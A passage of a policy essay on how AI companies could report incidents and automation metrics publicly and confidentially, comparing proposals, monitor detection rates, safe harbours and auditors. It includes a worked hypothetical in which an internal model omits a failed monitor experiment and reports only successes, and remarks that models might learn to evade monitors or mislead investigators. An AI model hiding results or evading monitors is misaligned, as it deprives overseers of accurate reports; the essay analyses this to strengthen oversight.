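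Published measures can become targets as well. Sarma and colleagues list optimisation pressure, leaked questions and scores that reach the maximum among the reasons benchmarks lose their value. Optimisation pressure could also make Anthropic's index less useful. A company could tell its researchers to send a second instruction halfway through each task if it wanted to look cautious, or tell them not to if it wanted to impress investors.

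Keeping the figures confidential does not fully resolve any of these objections, strong as they are. An official can misread a rise from 40 to 120 as easily as a journalist can, though the official may be able to demand an explanation. A company can also choose the most convenient definition when it reports privately, if the form allows it. And if a supervisor can order a company to stop using its agents when a figure gets too high, the company has a powerful reason to keep that figure low. Publishing the figures means that customers and investors react to them too, but it also means that more people can notice when something is wrong.

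Early publication may also bring less agreement than its supporters hope. CSET found that experts who expect rapid automation and experts who expect a plateau can both explain away the same evidence. The first group could take the 26% as a step towards full automation, while the second could say that Claude had taken over the easiest quarter of the work and the rest would be much harder. More figures would narrow this dispute only if the two sides said in advance which results would change their minds.

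### Publishing more than the number

A company can prevent some of these misunderstandings by publishing its detection rate with the count. In the example above, readers could divide 40 by 20% and 120 by 60%, and get 200 both times. They would then see that only the monitors had changed.

But the company has to estimate its detection rate, for instance by staging 100 incidents and counting how many its monitors catch. If they catch 20, the true rate could reasonably be from 13% to 29%, so the 40 real incidents detected would imply a total of about 140 to 300. If they catch 60, the 120 real incidents detected would imply a total of about 175 to 240. Better monitors therefore give a more precise estimate as well as a higher count.

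Staged incidents may also be easier to catch than real ones. If the monitors caught 60% of staged incidents but only 30% of real ones, a company with 200 real incidents would find 60 and estimate a total of 100. Models that learn to hide their behaviour would make this worse. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's fairly obvious misbehaviour. It said that seeing much less misbehaviour in future models could be more concerning, because they might have learned to evade the monitors.

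Readers also need the number of tasks, so that they can correct for both task volume and the share of incidents detected. Suppose the company's agents carried out one million tasks in the first quarter and three million in the second. The reported rate would appear unchanged at 40 incidents per million tasks. After correcting for detection as well, the rate would have fallen from 200 per million to about 67.

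Anthropic supplied one of these two pieces in September. Mint reported that Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in all. Mint gave no estimate of how many decisions the monitor wrongly allowed. Ghaffary reported that Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could investigate how many were wrongly allowed, and check the grades in the automation index, without publishing the records.

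When a definition changes, the publisher can keep the old series running for a while. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 63 in early August and 51 in September, after changing the tests behind the score. Anyone who compared only the two numbers would think the model had got worse.

The same thing could happen with incidents. If a company counted 120 under its old definition and 90 under a new one, it could publish both for that quarter, and readers would know that the drop of 30 came from the change in definition. If it published only the 90, it would seem to have cut its incidents by a quarter. METR still shows its original series of time horizons beside the current one, but the original stops with models from November 2025. Running two series takes extra work, and the old one is no longer worth the effort once models are too capable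 for it to measure. METR warns that even its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

For the most sensitive figures, a company could publish the definition and keep the value confidential. It might explain what it counts as computing power for internal agents without revealing how much it uses. Critics could then point out, for example, that the definition leaves out agents that prepare training data.

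Withholding a definition can cause confusion even when the value is public. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compared Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities with Anthropic's internal version. On Anthropic's version, its model Claude Mythos seemed to represent about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates on Epoch AI's version put the model on the existing trend. Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess was that Anthropic's version contained more coding and agent tasks, and a published list of the tests would have shown whether he was right.

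Publishing a definition without values has limits too, because critics can't tell which parts of the definition are worth arguing about. METR's rule on cheating might have looked like a technical detail until METR published three horizons that differed by a factor of 24. A government office that held the confidential values could help by publishing how much they depended on the definition. For example, it might announce that counting near misses would have raised the industry's total by 40%, without revealing the total.

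## How can public and confidential reporting be combined?

A company can publish a metric's definition and report its value confidentially to the government. Several proposals would divide incident reports and other metrics between the public and the government in a similar way. They differ mainly in how much people outside government would see.

### The main proposals

CSET described a two-tier system in which companies would give a government agency detailed, sensitive data on AI R&D automation and give the public a more general account. IFP would make more of this information public. It wants companies to publish most metrics voluntarily and would reserve legal mandates for information about how they manage risk.

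*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, covers only incidents and makes seven recommendations. Companies would have to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases. Governments would require better ways of tracing an agent to its operator, specify which data companies must keep, and try out safe harbours for early, candid reports. Companies would also have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they made the repairs and shared the lessons with the industry.

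*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts information by who should receive it. Details of how a company develops its models, including its compute and upcoming training runs, would go only to government. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes giving independent auditors deep access to companies' non-public information so the auditors can verify claims about safety and security. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

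Anthropic has privately shown members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), under the bill companies would publish safety plans and reports on new models, and tell the Commerce Department about major safety incidents.

| Proposal | Government | Other companies | Auditors or experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Detailed data on AI R&D automation | No separate channel | No separate channel | A general account |
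| IFP | Incident reports and risk summaries | Same as the public | Outside evaluators organised by a federal agency | Most metrics, voluntarily; risk frameworks, by law |
| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including internal ones | Lessons from investigations | Independent investigation of serious cases | No separate recommendation |
| Kolt and colleagues | Everything in the scheme | Risks, incidents and safeguards, if they contribute too | Similar to other companies | Not listed as a recipient |
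| Brundage and colleagues | No separate channel | No separate channel | Non-public records | The auditors' conclusions |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Major safety incidents | No separate channel | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | Safety plans and reports on new models |

### Four versions of one report

A company can describe the same incident in a full report to government, a summary for the public, a technical lesson for other companies and a notice to anyone affected. Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol to label documents by how far recipients may pass them on. Red limits a document to the people who received it, amber to those in their organisations (and sometimes their clients) who need it, and green to the wider security community. Anyone may share a document marked clear, the label that NIST, NSA and CISA put on their October practices. An AI company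 could mark its transcripts red, the technical lesson green and the public summary clear. But these labels have no expiry date, so a combined scheme also needs rules for when to change them.

A company can first send the government a brief notice, then add detail as the investigation proceeds. OpenAI has admitted that it should have done this with Australia, as Fischer and Presta report. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would allow 72 hours for reporting critical incidents. The full report should leave out very little, because the agency may need to question the company's account. The company could withhold material such as customers' personal data, but the agency should decide what else the report can omit. If the report revealed a biological risk, for example, the agency would pass it to other parts of government. The agency would release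 more of the report once the company had fixed the fault.

The company can delay the public summary until it has warned those affected and repaired any urgent weakness, but the delay needs a limit. The federal practices advise sharing details as early as feasible, which a company could interpret as a week or a year. A useful summary would include the company's name, the date, what the model did and how the company found out. It could leave out how the monitors work, but it should indicate what kind of material has been omitted. If the company drafted the summary and the agency approved the cuts, neither could hide an embarrassing fact alone. A new case of harm, or a public claim by the company that contradicts the confidential report, could trigger earlier release.

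Other companies need much less detail, and may need it within hours. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes a formal report to government from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. A notice to other companies might describe the fault and how to test for it, without naming the company that found it. That company could make the first redactions, but the agency could send the notice itself if the company refused or took too long. Finding the same fault at a second company would be a good reason to alert the whole industry.

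A channel for such lessons already exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and it is unclear exactly how companies use it.

Kolt and colleagues would send lessons only to companies that contribute their own. This gives companies a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing. But a company that stayed out would miss fixes its rivals had learned, and its users and neighbours would bear some of the risk. Urgent warnings should probably go to every developer, while less pressing lessons go only to contributors.

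Companies should usually notify victims directly first. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company, counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. The notice should state when the agent reached the victim's systems and what it accessed or changed, but the company can remove the names of other victims. The recipient should be free to publish the notice, as Australia's prime minister did with the news about the Medicare portal.

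### A hidden failure

Suppose an AI company asks an internal model to run 12 experiments on a new monitor for catching sabotage. The monitor fails in one of them, but the model leaves that experiment out of its summary and reports 11 successes. A researcher notices the missing result before the company starts using the monitor, so nobody outside the company is harmed.

The table shows one way to report this event. The 15-day stage matches California's deadline for reporting critical incidents, though the event would almost certainly fall below the state's threshold.

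| Recipient | After one day | After 15 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | A notice that an internal model hid a result, with no known harm | The full report, including the logs and the results of a search for similar cases | Evidence that the repair worked, and any repeat cases |
| Other companies | Nothing, unless they probably have the same fault | Advice to compare AI summaries with the original logs, and a test for the problem | An improved test |
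| Those affected | A warning to the company's own teams that used the summary | A warning to any outside partner who received it | A correction to anyone found later |
| Auditor | Access to the preserved logs | A check of the company's search | A check of the repair |
| Public | Nothing | A short summary naming the company | The full report, without personal data or unrepaired weaknesses |

The company's search for earlier cases matters as much as the original event, because readers could not tell from the first case alone whether the model had done this once or habitually. If the company checked 2,000 earlier experiments and found hidden failures in four, the public summary could give a rate of two per 1,000.

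Investigators should not rely on the same model to search the logs, since it might hide the other failures too. National Law Review notes that the federal practices advise people to verify the key facts themselves and to use models from a different family as a further check. Auditors have the same problem. Matias and Zhang (2026) warn in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers lack reliable ways to reduce the problem.

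The proposals disagree about who, if anyone, should be told about this event. GovAI wants the rules to cover near misses and internal use, so it would require the company to report the event to government. The company might dispute that this was a near miss, but it probably was, because a faulty monitor could have let real sabotage through. If the experiment had been about a slightly faster way to train models, the company could argue that no harm was possible, although the model's dishonesty would have been just as worrying.

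Under Kolt and colleagues' scheme, government, participating companies and independent experts would learn about the event, but the public would have no right to a report even after a year. IFP wants companies to publish incidents that arise from substantial automation of AI research, so it would favour a public account, but the bills it supports would require companies to report incidents only to government. One of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would also require reports on internal models that have shown they can greatly speed up AI research. The government might hear about this model because of its abilities, even if the model had hidden nothing.

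Anthropic's bill would probably not require a report, because the event was far from a major safety incident. The federal practices might cover the event if hiding one result counts as a "significant" action that compromises human oversight, but those practices are voluntary.

### The share of compute used by agents

If the share of the company's compute used by its internal AI agents rises from 18% to 22% in one quarter, nobody outside the company needs a warning and other companies have no fault to repair, so fewer recipients need the report under the combined scheme.

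| Recipient | One day after the quarter ends | After 15 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | An alert if the share has passed an agreed level | The exact share and what the agents did | Any corrections |
| Auditor | Access to the records of computer use | A check of the share and the definition | A check of the corrections |
| Public | The definition, if it has changed | A range, such as 20–30% | The exact share, 22% |

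A range protects the company but can mislead readers. This rise of four percentage points would move the company from the 10–20% range to the 20–30% range, and readers could tell only that the share had risen by less than 20 points. A rise from 21% to 29% would be twice as large but would not change the published range. Publishing the exact share a year later would correct both impressions.

The proposals differ more on this metric than on the incident. Kolt and colleagues would give compute figures only to government because the figures are commercially valuable, and Chan and colleagues also favour confidential reporting. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide their compute. It argues that the public interest in knowing how far a company has automated its research outweighs the company's commercial concerns, but it would exempt breakthroughs that foreign rivals lack.

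IFP also presents its proposal as a return to earlier practice. In 2020, OpenAI published details of how it had trained GPT-3, and in 2022, Google published detailed research on how compute and data affect a model's abilities. But a current breakdown of compute reveals a company's plans as well as its past methods, so these examples support delayed publication more than immediate release. Publication would be voluntary under IFP's proposal, so a company that disagreed could decline to publish.

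CSET suggested a more revealing figure, the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. A company might give agents more compute just to write routine code, but if it also let them choose most of the experiments, this would suggest that its leaders trusted the agents' research judgement.

### Protection for those who report

Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. The main reason for a safe harbour is that companies fear lawsuits over such details.

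A safe harbour matters more when publication follows a confidential report. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a company would report confidentially if the chance of discovery was above 4%, but publicly only if it was above 20%. Suppose a confidential report followed by a public summary costs the company 6, and the penalty for concealment is still 50. The company then reports only if the chance of discovery is above 12%, so the prospect of publication makes it less candid with the government. A safe harbour that halves the cost to 3 lowers the threshold to 6%.

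A summary of *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme, while penalizing deliberate or negligent misreporting and using auditors to help detect it. The protection could be narrow. For example, a law might stop agencies from using the report itself against the company but still let victims sue over the incident with evidence from elsewhere. It could also withhold protection from companies that missed the deadline or failed to warn those affected.

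The White House task force's November recommendation is less clear. Shorouk News describes limits on liability meant to encourage AI companies to report. But Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences are overwhelmed by AI. If Geller's account is right, the relief would help a hospital that suffered an attack but might not help the developer whose agent carried it out.

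Lawyers may also keep the most useful documents out of any reporting scheme. The National Law Review article advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations, so that the findings stay privileged (protected from use in court). In the United States, a company that gives a privileged document to an agency usually loses that protection. Federal law makes an exception for documents that banks give their regulators, and Congress could write a similar one for AI.

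### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Safe harbours do little to reveal incidents that a company has decided to hide. An auditor can look for these incidents by comparing the company's reports with its logs, but the auditor may visit only once or twice a year. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a long period and can see decisions as managers make them. Anthropic's plan for outside evaluators would allow something like this. IFP would place government employees inside frontier companies as evaluators, but companies might be more guarded around them.

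Evaluators can have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate pay them. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's bill would let companies pay their evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator could still go easy on a company to be hired again. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the evaluator or requiring companies to change evaluators every few years. Matias and Zhang call for strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest.

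Anthropic's bill would require evaluators to warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The 72 hours would begin only when the assessment was finished, so an evaluator who noticed the danger in the first week of a three-month review might have no duty to report it until the review ended. A better rule would count the 72 hours from when the evaluator first had good reason to suspect the danger. The FRONTIER Act would also require independent audits, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered Anthropic's bill the weaker of the two, according to a comment on X quoted by CNA.

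### Secrecy as an excuse

A company that has reported an incident confidentially can say that the authorities are dealing with it and publish nothing more. It may also be able to say truthfully that it has followed the law. California, New York and Illinois define a critical incident in much the same way, and Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met that definition. A confidential channel with such a high threshold might receive very few reports, yet companies could still cite it when asked to disclose more.

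A new federal reporting channel could reduce the information the public gets now. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If the overridden laws included California's incident reporting rules, the state might have no reports to summarise in its anonymised annual publication.

Legislators could require the agency, but not the company, to keep reports confidential, so that a company could never cite confidentiality as a reason not to publish. They could also have reports become public on a fixed date unless the agency gave written reasons for an extension. The agency could publish the number of reports it still held past their release date.

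Few of these rules exist yet, so there is little direct evidence from AI companies. GovAI reports that voluntary investigations after incidents such as the Hugging Face breach produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. Without a release date, confidential reports can stay secret for years, as the FDA's database of device failures did for about 20 years.

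The best evidence for fixed dates comes from software security. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. In 2022, it reported that makers had fixed 351 (93%) of the 376 flaws it sent them under this rule from 2019 to 2021. They might have fixed many of these flaws anyway, but Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared makers' responses to a larger set of flaws and found that disclosure made them release repairs considerably faster.

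Software makers cannot ignore Project Zero's deadline because Project Zero already knows about the flaw and can publish it without their help. An AI company is often the only one that knows about an internal incident. A publication deadline would have the same force only if an agency, an auditor or an embedded evaluator also had the evidence and the right to publish it.
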